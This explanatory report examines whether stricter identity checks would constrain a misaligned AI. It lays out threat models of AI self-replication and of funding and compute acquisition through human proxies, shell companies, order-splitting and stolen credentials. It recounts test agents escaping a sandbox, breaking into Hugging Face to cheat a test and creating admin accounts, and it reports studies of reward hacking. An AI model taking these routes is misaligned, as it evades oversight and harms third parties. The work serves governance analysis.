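# Whether tightening identity verification would meaningfully constrain a misaligned AI

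## What identity checks do, and what tightening them would mean

Identity verification is how a bank, a public office or an online service establishes who it is dealing with. Its best-known form is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a firm verifies a customer's identity before, and sometimes during, a business relationship. Banks run these checks because anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require them to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions.

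Some writers on AI risk also want to use identity checks to constrain a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Such a system might need money, computing power or human helpers, and it would have to get them from people and firms. If those suppliers required proof of identity, the AI might be unable to get them. How much this would constrain the AI depends on whether it could get what it needs without passing the checks, and on what each check establishes.

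### An AI with an invented sponsor

Suppose a misaligned AI writes emails as a fictitious rich investor who is funding a software project. It wants to rent computers, open a bank account and pay a contractor.

The emails themselves meet no check. Anyone can claim to be rich in a message, and the recipient decides whether to believe it.

To rent the machines that AI models run on, the AI must go through a compute provider, whose identity checks can be easy to pass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks through software on its own) signs up for a simulated Amazon cloud account, with verification only by email and text message. Paying by card would indirectly add the identity check of the bank that issued the card. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that some compute and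 AI-model services accept cryptocurrency, and that whoever holds a wallet's cryptographic key controls the money in it, with or without a verified name.

A bank account is harder to get, because a bank will want an identity document and, if the customer applies online, usually a picture of their face. The AI Security Institute tests this step separately from the cloud sign-up and treats it as the barrier to traditional finance. Qu and colleagues likewise expect AI agents to have serious trouble with ordinary banking, because the agents have no identity as natural persons.

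When a contractor is hired, any identity check tends to be on the worker rather than the client. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 job listings on a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. Worker profiles there can carry identity-verification badges. Of the listings, 99 were posted through software channels, and the platform's data labelled the poster of each one as human. Some may well have been human, since people can also use those channels, but workers had no reliable way to tell. It is also unclear whom the worker has a contract with. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) lists the agent's developer, the company that owns the account and the platform as candidates.

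So the invented investor faces one serious identity check in three transactions. By contrast, an AI called Luna openly runs a shop in San Francisco, where humans have filled every role that required a legal person. Andon Labs, the company behind it, signed the lease and supplied $100,000 and a corporate card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. NBC News reported that the company's founders and staff opened Luna's bank and email accounts and still approve large purchases. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna chose the shop's two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them. A misaligned AI would lack such honest sponsors, so it would have to manage without one or find a human proxy, a person who knowingly or unknowingly passes a check on behalf of someone or something else.

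### What a check can establish

A firm may use an identity check to find out whether a document is genuine, whether the applicant is the person named in it, whether the applicant is a human who has not already enrolled under another name, or who really controls a company or account.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, part of the US government's standard on digital identity, sets out a procedure for checking documents and people. "Resolution" establishes that the applicant is a real person and unique in the population the service covers. "Validation" establishes that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and "verification" establishes that the applicant is the person the issuer gave it to. No step deals with who will control the account afterwards.

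Most everyday checks cover less than NIST's full procedure. The table shows what each can establish when it works as intended. A liveness check tests whether a living person, rather than an image or recording, is in front of the camera.

| Check | Genuine document? | Person it names? | Distinct human? | Real controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | No | No | No | No |
| Inspection of an identity document | Yes | No | No | No |
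| Face match with liveness check | No | Yes | Living person, perhaps enrolled twice | No |
| CAPTCHA puzzle | No | No | Human, but not distinct | No |
| Personhood credential | No | No | Yes | No |
| Company's declaration of its owners | No | No | No | If the declaration is true |

The table has a CAPTCHA row because people often confuse CAPTCHAs with identity checks. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a paper on telling AI agents and humans apart, distinguishes these puzzles, which test what kind of thing is responding, from identity protocols, which rely on a trusted authority that has enrolled someone and vouches for who they are.

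The right-hand column matters most for a misaligned AI. A human proxy with a valid passport is a real and distinct person whose face matches the photograph, so the proxy correctly passes every check on the document and the person. The firm still does not know who will give the instructions.

### An ordinary KYC check, step by step

NIST's standard does not bind private banks, but their checks follow much the same order. The applicant supplies a name, date of birth, address and government identification number, along with an identity document. Staff or software check the document's format and security features, look for signs of tampering, and may compare its details with the issuing office's records. Then they compare the applicant's face with the photograph. Under NIST's guidelines, a trained employee can do this in person or over video, or an algorithm can do it with no employee present.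 Firms that verify identity remotely often add a liveness check.

The bank then screens the customer by comparing the name with sanctions lists and other watchlists. This does little against an AI using an invented or borrowed name, because the lists cover people and organisations that governments already know about.

A full KYC check continues after the account opens. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, sets out four duties for US firms in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. They must identify and verify customers, do the same for the owners of corporate customers, understand what the relationship is for so they can draw up a risk profile, and monitor transactions to report suspicious ones. Firms in a hurry tend to focus on the identity checks. Wolcott (2024), in *KYC Update*, reports the view of Uri Rivner, who runs a fraud-detection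 company, that many quick sign-up tools verify identity but don't perform KYC, because they confirm a name without showing whether the customer's behaviour makes sense.

That distinction also applies to AI. Monitoring is the only step that might catch an account whose human proxy passed all the initial checks. It may not, though, because a bank looking for money laundering has no particular reason to flag an account that receives modest payments and spends them on servers.

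The legal duty to do all this falls on gatekeepers, the firms that the law or their own policy makes responsible for a check. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) lists the firms covered by the US customer due diligence rule: federally regulated banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and certain futures firms. Compute providers and labour marketplaces are not on the list, so any checks they do are either required by some other law or voluntary.

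### Companies and the people behind them

Accounts can also belong to companies, which have no face to match against an ID. AML rules therefore require identifying the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. This is hardest with a shell company, which has no real business of its own but can still hold accounts and assets.

Under the US test, a company's beneficial owners are everyone who holds 25% or more of its equity, directly or through other companies, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. In FinCEN's worked example, Betty holds 20% of a company through one firm and 16⅔% through another, for a total of 36⅔%, so she counts. Carl and Diane hold 16⅔% each and do not count. Every company has between one and five beneficial owners, because the test counts an individual who runs it even if nobody holds 25%.

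The bank learns who these people are mostly by asking whoever opens the account for the company. It may rely on the names it is given unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on them. It need not investigate the ownership structure, and it may verify an absent owner's identity from a photocopied document. FinCEN forbids naming "nominees" or "straw men", but it makes the company responsible for answering honestly. Since February 2026, banks have also been allowed to skip this process when an existing corporate customer opens another account, unless they have reason for doubt or their own risk procedures call for it.

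An ownership register, an official record of companies' beneficial owners, lets a bank or investigator compare the answer with that record. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, has tightened its recommendation on company ownership and added definitions of nominee shareholders and directors, according to its list of revisions. Andres Knobel, who studies beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, wrote in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that only a few of more than 140 jurisdictions offered public registers.

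In Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), Knobel distinguishes companies where a human uses AI to handle the paperwork or invent a false identity from companies where the AI itself makes the decisions. If a human remains in control, the problem is an old one, much like finding the person behind a nominee. If the AI decides, the beneficial ownership form can't be filled in truthfully, because it requires a human name and no human is in charge. Knobel proposes counting anyone who benefits financially as an owner. That works when people use AI to enrich themselves, but less well against a misaligned AI that keeps the money for its own purposes.

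### What reformers propose

Proposals to tighten all this fall into three families.

Stricter customer checks would apply to more firms or require more from firms already covered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify any customer whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold, record what the project is for and screen the customer's name against watchlists. A related idea is the agent identifier, a persistent label that lets others trace an AI agent's actions to the agent or to a responsible party. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes such a label as the starting point for "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm also asks which legal person is ultimately responsible for the software.

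Stricter company transparency rules would target the corporate route. In ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes suspending remote company formation and requiring a human to appear in person when a company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib instead propose letting AIs run companies openly through a new legal form, the "A-corp", which identifiable humans must own. In the version described in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the founders disclose those owners and a public record tracks later changes.

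Personhood checks test only whether a user is a person, not who they are. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (2024) describes the goal as a test that is easy for humans and hard for AI. The leading design is the personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one.

### Four objections

Critics' first worry is displacement, where making one route harder moves unwanted activity to another route, provider or person. Here, the activity would most likely move to a human proxy. ACAMS Today concedes that, under its own proposal, an AI could hire a nominee to turn up in person. Knobel replies that at least one human would then be involved and liable. That would help investigators after the fact but do much less to stop the AI beforehand.

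Each added step also slows down honest customers, and some of them cannot complete it. NIST provides for trained referees to help applicants who lack the required documents or have recently changed their name, but this takes staff time. Firms also compete to make signing up easy. Wolcott describes payment and crypto companies advertising nearly instant sign-up with minimal checks.

Tighter identity checks would also reduce privacy, and the loss would grow with coverage. Under the US rule, a bank keeps the names, birth dates, addresses and identification numbers of a company's owners for five years after the account closes. If compute providers and online platforms did the same for every customer, far more firms would hold this information, and anonymous use of ordinary services would become rare.

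The last objection is that enforcement is weak. Kathryn Westmore of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Wolcott that a range of payment firms kept operating despite AML fines in other jurisdictions or clear links to Russia. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) argues that the problem is deeper in company law, because governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, companies can quickly move to a laxer jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for the fees companies pay.

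### Rules written for human offenders

Legislators and regulators wrote these rules with people in mind. FinCEN says the US ownership rule is meant to "prevent criminals and terrorists from misusing companies". An identity check keeps some of these people out. It also leaves a record, which deters others because people can be arrested or shamed.

An AI has no body to arrest and may feel nothing like shame. LoPucki called companies under the control of algorithms "harder to catch and impossible to punish". Arbel and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that an AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a court that can seize those things has some hold over it. But the court would first have to know which assets serve which AI, and a KYC check doesn't establish that. Deterrence still largely works on the people and firms around the AI, namely the proxy who lends a name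 and the bank or formation agent that could lose its licence.

The record of identity checks against money launderers therefore does not by itself show that tighter checks would hold back a misaligned AI. That inference needs evidence about how well AI systems do at passing the checks, how carefully firms apply them, and how easily an AI could find a human willing to help.

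## Threat analysis: where a misaligned AI would meet an identity check

An identity check constrains an AI only if the AI has to pass it. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of 201 tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves, splits that task into four parts: acquiring resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, finding computers to run a copy on, and keeping the copy running. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Identity checks mostly affect acquiring resources and finding computers. Preventing theft of the weights is a matter of computer security, and checks affect a running copy only if someone can trace it through the accounts it uses.

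### Four effects a check could have

Whether identity checks would meaningfully constrain a misaligned AI depends on what they are meant to do. A check could stop the AI from ever getting the account, money or server it was after. It could delay the AI, which helps if people use the time. It could let the AI get a few accounts but not hundreds. And an attempt to pass the check could leave evidence that leads someone to the AI or to a person helping it.

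A check can have one of these effects without the others. If a persistent applicant always gets through eventually, the check prevents nothing, but it may still limit the number of accounts. If a human proxy passes on the first try, the check causes no delay, but it leaves the bank with a real person's name and photograph, which are of little use unless somebody has a reason to look at them.

Prevention is by far the hardest goal to achieve, because one lax supplier can defeat it. Limiting scale only requires checks to work most of the time at most suppliers.

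### An agent that pays its own way

Qu and colleagues give the most explicit model of an AI operating without human support. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources to sustain itself and acts online without ongoing human participation. Such an agent need not be misaligned. In their model, the developer sets its overall goal, which might be to earn money, and the agent never rewrites it. But the model also applies to a misaligned AI that has escaped its developer, because it would have the same expenses.

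The model has four levels. At Level 1 the agent is a capable tool that depends on a sponsor for its accounts, computers and money. Anyone who wants to stop it can end the process or revoke its credentials.

At Level 2 the agent controls its own funds and breaks even. The condition is

E[R] ≥ C_op, where C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period. This cost covers running the AI model (C_inf), outside tools and services (C_tool), rented servers and storage (C_cloud), transaction fees (C_tx), and money wasted on failed attempts (C_retry).

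The sums involved can be small. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's claim that its model runs for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. They also cite a report of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If both numbers held for the same agent, it would just about cover its costs. But the blogging report is weak evidence for this, since it comes from a LinkedIn post and a person presumably owned the account that collected the money. For harder work, they cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which the agent they call state of the art completed 2.5%. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so that number is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

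A Level 2 agent has money but still runs on a particular host or through what Qu and colleagues call an "identity-gated account". This dependence is the choke point in their model because the agent stops if the host closes the account, however much money it has.

At Level 3 the agent gets past the choke point by keeping several copies running in different places, so that no single account matters. It persists if

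λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which it brings new working copies online and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut them down. Level 4 adds the ability to revise its own tools, code and strategy when platforms change their rules or defences. Qu and colleagues think the components for all this already exist, but they concede that reliability over long tasks and safe self-modification are unsolved, and that fully self-sovereign agents did not exist when they wrote in April 2026.

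Identity checks affect both conditions. A rejected application wastes time and computing power, which adds to C_retry, and a human proxy may want payment. Checks also lower λ_spawn. Suppose hosts shut down two copies a week and each new copy needs a new account. To replace them, the agent has to make about ten applications a week if one in five succeeds, and about forty if one in twenty does. Forty applications a week isn't many for software. A rise in λ_takedown could hurt the agent more, if providers use the failed applications to find the copies already running.

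Qu and colleagues doubt that cloud companies, platforms or governments could prevent such agents entirely. An agent can spread across providers and countries and hold its own cryptocurrency, so they argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They likewise expect legal liability to deter law-abiding developers but not anonymous or malicious ones.

This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it seems right, since closing every route everywhere would be very hard. Identity checks could still help without doing that if they reduced the number of such agents, because ten would be a much smaller problem than ten million. Qu and colleagues answer that rare things can still do disproportionate harm, as early malware and botnets did. They still recommend adding friction for automated customers, including checks that a human is present in sensitive settings.

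They also expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a cut, since that gives the developer a reason to build them. Identity rules are of some use there, because a human is collecting money and investigators might find that person when they convert it to ordinary currency. If an AI keeps everything in its own wallet, investigators have no such person to find.

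### Agents made of text files

An AI might be able to copy itself without stealing its weights or renting powerful chips. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from 2026, considers agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that lets a language model act over long periods. Each agent is distinguished by a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, while the language model runs on the servers of the company that supplies it. To copy itself, the agent only has to put those files on another server and start the program there.

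That changes where identity checks would have to happen. The agent needs a small, ordinary server, which some hosting companies provide for free, so at first there may be no payment and no bank involved. It also needs continued access to a language model. The essay lists four ways to shut down such an agent: the host can close the server, the model supplier can refuse service, financial firms can cut off its money, or someone can exploit a security flaw in its software. None requires knowing who the customer is, although the first three would be easier if firms knew. The essay suggests that financial firms work out how to detect agents among their customers and when to require stricter KYC checks from them.

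The essay rates this as a lesser threat than a model escaping with its own weights, and compares it to computer viruses. One of its examples suggests how hard a takedown can be, even when the software can't plan. In 2021 police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a long-running piece of malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

### Could sellers of computing power shut it out?

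An AI running on its own stolen weights needs much more hardware. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that people worried about AI were neglecting this danger and should make a non-proliferation treaty their first priority. Others disagree among themselves about how easily lawful sellers could shut such an AI out.

Optimists accept that an AI might get money through crime, but think it would struggle to spend it on computing power. Large purchases attract attention, and the police can question the firms that sell it. The AI would also have to hide while trying to keep up with companies that have far more chips.

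Pessimists point out that suitable chips are already in data centres, offices and gaming computers all over the world, that many small firms rent them out with few questions, and that a country that wants the business can keep its rules loose. Running one copy of a model also takes a modest number of chips. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. If a very large model takes up roughly five terabytes, one copy would need at least eight of these servers, or 64 chips, which is as many as plenty of ordinary start-ups rent.

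In November 2024, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. METR thought an AI's lack of legal standing might make buying chips harder, but that shell companies would probably defeat basic KYC checks and that an AI could also use consumer graphics cards. METR was less sure that rogue replication would be among the most important dangers from AI.

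Pessimists and optimists largely agree that controls on compute could limit a rogue AI's scale, but disagree about whether anything could stop it entirely. A pessimist can accept that governments could keep it away from most of the world's chips and still think nobody could take away the last few. An optimist can accept that a few copies would survive. How much those copies matter depends on how fast other AI development is moving. If leading AI companies are advancing quickly, a rogue AI with a few hundred chips falls further behind every month, but if governments have agreed to slow AI development, it has time to catch up, and the slowdown becomes harder to sustain.

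Proposed customer checks for compute may miss this sort of buyer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) sets its threshold to capture frontier model development and excludes the computing power used to run finished models.

### Which routes have a check on them

The table sorts the main routes by whether anyone would ask an AI to prove its identity. "Self-custodied" cryptocurrency is held in the owner's own wallet rather than in an exchange account.

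| Route | Is there an identity check? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Yes, required by AML rules | A human proxy can pass it |
| Forming a company | Often only a declaration of who owns it | The declaration may be false |
| Renting computers | Depends on the provider | Providers with weak checks, and free services |
| Hiring people | Usually on the worker, not the client | The client can remain unknown |
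| Self-custodied cryptocurrency | None for holding or sending it; usually one at an exchange | Sellers who accept it directly |
| Stolen accounts and machines | The rightful owner has already passed it | Everything, until someone notices |
| The developer's own systems | None of the KYC kind | Whatever the developer's security allows |

Banking is the only case in the table where a serious identity check is the norm. Tightening that check would matter most for an AI that has to use ordinary money, for example because its landlord or chip supplier won't accept anything else. An AI that earns and spends cryptocurrency might never face a bank's check, although the people it pays probably would when they converted their earnings into ordinary money for everyday purchases. Investigators could look at those people's bank records, but only once they suspected the payments.

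Tighter checks would make the least difference to the bottom two rows, because an AI using someone else's account would be unaffected even if every bank and cloud company verified every customer perfectly.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they used a lot of computing power to look for a way out and found one through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and went looking for them.

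The agents got in by using other people's accounts. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to a message board the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning: "We now have existing HF accounts." Over the next three days the agents combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories.

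By OpenAI's count, the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI's technical report says the agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. The part of the application they contacted required no login.

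As far as the published accounts show, no identity check stood in the agents' way. Stricter checks at sign-up wouldn't have helped, because the people who opened the accounts were presumably who they said they were, but their credentials had leaked. The agents also didn't need a bank account or rented computers, because they ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense throughout.

Identity records did not expose them either. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent framework had carried out many thousands of actions, but Hugging Face did not yet know which language model it used. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's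 investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the culprit by comparing this technical evidence, a week after the intrusion ended.

The case is a limited guide to how a misaligned AI would behave in the wild. The agents set out to cheat on a test, although OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might help the group. They made no attempt to earn a living, so the incident doesn't show how they would have managed if they had needed to open an account and pay for servers. But it does show that current AI agents can find and use stolen access on a large scale without anyone telling them to, and an AI that can do that has less need to use routes that have identity checks.

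It also shows that KYC has little to do with an AI inside its developer's own systems. On 19 July the agents gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Those accounts were a kind of identity, but they belonged to software, and passwords, keys and permissions govern them. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

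An AI could behave this way without wanting freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 investigation of whether AIs could start "rogue deployments", meaning unauthorised copies or tasks running inside AI companies. It traces the motive to training that rewards models for appearing to solve a problem by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. An AI with that habit might take extra computing power from its developer just to finish a job, and it would not go through a customer identity check to get it.

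### A worked example

For the routes that do have a check, arithmetic with hypothetical numbers helps show what tightening it would achieve.

Suppose an AI wants N accounts and keeps applying until it has them. Each application passes with probability p. Each failed application has a probability d of triggering an investigation that ends the whole operation.

On any one attempt, then, the AI passes with probability p, or fails and gets caught with probability (1−p)d, or fails and carries on. Failures that lead nowhere just return it to where it was, so only the first two outcomes matter. The chance that it gets its next account before an investigation stops it is

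p / (p + (1−p)d)

and the chance that it gets all N is that fraction raised to the power N.

| Chance of passing (p) | Chance that a failure ends the operation (d) | Gets 1 account | Gets 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 83% | 16% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 91% | 40% |

The check in the second row is four times as strict as the one in the first. It cuts an AI's chance of getting ten accounts from one in six to almost none, but an AI that needs only one account still has an even chance. Identity checks therefore look much more promising for limiting how many accounts an AI can get than for preventing it from getting any.

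In the third row the check is just as strict, but investigators follow up a tenth as many failures. The AI's chance of getting ten accounts rises to 40%, more than twice its chance under the lax check in the first row. Follow-up matters as much as strictness because a failed application hardly sets the AI back unless somebody acts on it. With no follow-up, the strict check would only raise the average number of applications needed for ten accounts from 50 to 200.

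A stricter check can even make it harder to follow up on failures. Suppose a bank has 100,000 honest applicants a year and enough staff to investigate 50 failures. If its check wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants, the staff can investigate 5% of the 1,000 failures. If a stricter check rejects 5%, they can investigate only 1% of the 5,000 failures. With p at 5% and d at 1%, the AI has about an 18% chance of getting its ten accounts, up slightly from 16% before the bank tightened its check. The bank would have turned away 4,000 more honest people for no gain. It would do better if it hired more investigators or picked out suspicious failures better than at random.

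These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that p stays the same, but real attempts probably wouldn't be independent. If whatever worked once worked every time, the AI would need to succeed only once, and its chance of getting ten accounts would be the same as its chance of getting one, which is 83%, 51% or 91% in the three rows. But banks that share information about failures could make each later attempt harder. The formula also ignores that a bank might catch an account after opening it, which would help the defenders.

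It also leaves out the unchecked routes. If the AI has a 30% chance of getting everything it needs through stolen access or cryptocurrency, independently of how it fares with the accounts, its overall chance of success is about 41% under the lax check in the first row and about 30% under the strict check in the second. The stricter check almost closes the account route but lowers the AI's overall chance by only about a quarter.

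## Design analysis: what each proposed check can and cannot prove

What passing a check proves depends on the check's design, a difference that the pass-or-fail arithmetic above leaves out. A misaligned AI with a human proxy might pass any of the checks, so how much a check constrains it depends largely on how many proxies it would need and what evidence they would leave.

### Checking the biggest buyers of computing power

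In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that the US government make compute providers identify their largest customers, defined as those whose chips perform at least a set total number of operations. Providers can calculate this total from the chip-hours they bill for, without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest initially setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. In 2023, that threshold would have covered only a handful of models.

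A customer who ordered that much at once would go through the check before getting access. If a customer's use grew gradually, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off access at 100% if the check was still incomplete.

The check resembles a bank's checks on its customers. The customer names its directors, board members and beneficial owners, and the provider compares the details with government registries. The provider also asks what the computing power is for, watches for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, and reports high-risk customers to the government. Most of the suggested warning signs concern sanctions and links to particular countries, which need not apply to an AI. Two others that might catch an AI are an unclear source of funding and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

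In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, and they say providers should make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This check would stop an AI from applying in its own name, but not from applying through a shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would help with shell companies, but as Arbel and colleagues note, companies formed in the US are now exempt. They also suggested spot checks by government investigators, which seem more promising because there would be few customers to check.

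Those small numbers are the main reason to put a strict check on large compute orders rather than on small accounts. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with sales staff, so somebody at the provider already deals with the customer. Suppose a thorough investigation costs $5,000. That is 0.01% of a $50 million order, but more than 20 years' revenue from a customer who pays $20 a month for a small server. A provider that rents out compute can also switch off a customer's access at any time, which a chip seller can't do.

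Unfortunately, a misaligned AI may not need a large order. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the 64 chips that might run one copy of a very large model would take

2 × 10²⁵ / (64 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ seconds

to reach the threshold, which is about ten years at full speed.

Splitting an order is also easier for a self-copying AI than for a company training a model. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke up their transactions to stay below the limit. Egan and Heim expect similar attempts with compute, and propose that providers share information to find customers who spread their purchases around. Antitrust law might get in the way, but they point to private set intersection, a technique that lets two firms find their shared customers without revealing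 the rest. Training runs are also harder to split because developers want their chips in one place with fast connections between them. Separate copies of a finished model don't need those connections, so each can run on its own small cluster, from its own provider, without any disguise.

More efficient training weakens the scheme further. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year, a model that costs $50 million to train today will cost about $1.6 million in five years. Egan and Heim would let the government lower the threshold as this happens. But a lower threshold covers more ordinary customers, and strict checks were affordable because there were few customers to check. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are a harder problem because someone else has already done the training. An AI or a person needs only enough chips to run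 the model, and a threshold based on training will not detect that use.

An identity check on access to large amounts of compute is most useful against a misaligned AI that is trying to train a stronger successor or catch up with leading AI companies.

### Two American cloud rules

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) took almost the opposite approach, with a light check on a great many accounts. It would have covered any US service that rents out basic computing resources, including free trials and small virtual servers. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment (including any cryptocurrency wallet) and the internet addresses used to reach the account. They would have verified the customer's identity before opening the account and kept the records for at least two years after it closed or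 was last used.

That would have reached the small accounts that Egan and Heim leave alone. But the rule exempted an account once the provider had used reasonable diligence to establish that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. "US person" included citizens, permanent residents, companies formed in the US and anyone located there. The exemption fit the rule's purpose, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, described as stopping foreign hackers from using American cloud services. But a misaligned AI's human proxy might well be American, and the proxy's account would then be exempt once the provider had established this.

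Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' large training runs within 15 days of learning about them. The rule's definition of a worrying model includes one that could evade human control through deception, but the reporting duty applies when someone trains such a model. The rule has no provision for a model that is itself a customer.

Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year. Instead, in January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

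In November 2026, the department issued a different rule on cloud computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a gap in the controls on shipping chips.

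"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, enough to run almost a dozen copies of the very large model in the earlier example. The size of the limit hardly matters for a misaligned AI, because the rule depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their Chinese customers are, but little reason to look harder at anyone else.

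### Checks by the companies that supply models

AI companies have started to check some of their users. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring government identification from developers who wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its API, and one person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Later that year Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in countries it doesn't serve, such as China.

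These checks better suit the agents described earlier that are made of text files and depend on another company's language model. The model supplier handles every request such an agent makes, so it can notice strange behaviour and link it to an account. A bank or a server company mostly can't. The 90-day limit also restricts scale, since verifying twenty organisations would take documents from twenty people, or almost five years using one person's documents.

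Even so, the supplier learns only who opened the account. An agent that uses a legitimate customer's leaked key appears to be that verified customer, as the Hugging Face intrusion suggests. An agent that runs on an open-weight model has no supplier to check its identity. Checks by AI companies will therefore work best while downloadable models are too weak to run such an agent.

### How a personhood credential works

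Personhood credentials require much less than KYC. The design set out in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain et al., 2024) relies on two limits of AI systems at the time: they could not pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. The design requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody can use it to trace what that person does online.

To get a personhood credential, a person first enrols with an issuer, which might be a government office or a private organisation. The issuer must check that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. It could use official documents, or scan part of the applicant's body and compare the result with earlier scans. Requiring people to enrol in person makes this step harder for an AI.

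To create a typical credential, Maria's phone then generates a secret number, k, and derives a public code from it. The issuer adds the public code to a list of everyone it has enrolled, but never sees k.

When a website asks Maria to prove that she is a person, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The statement is "I know the secret behind one of the codes on this list." The website can verify the proof in a moment. If the list has a million codes, the website learns that one of a million people's secrets produced the proof, but not which one.

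That alone would let Maria open a thousand accounts, so the phone also computes a pseudonym:

n = H(k, s)

where s is the name of the website and H is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The proof shows that n came from the same secret k. If Maria tries to open a second account on the same website, her phone has to produce the same n, and the website can refuse. If the website bans her, she stays banned. On another website s is different, so n is different too, and the two websites can't tell that they share a user even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

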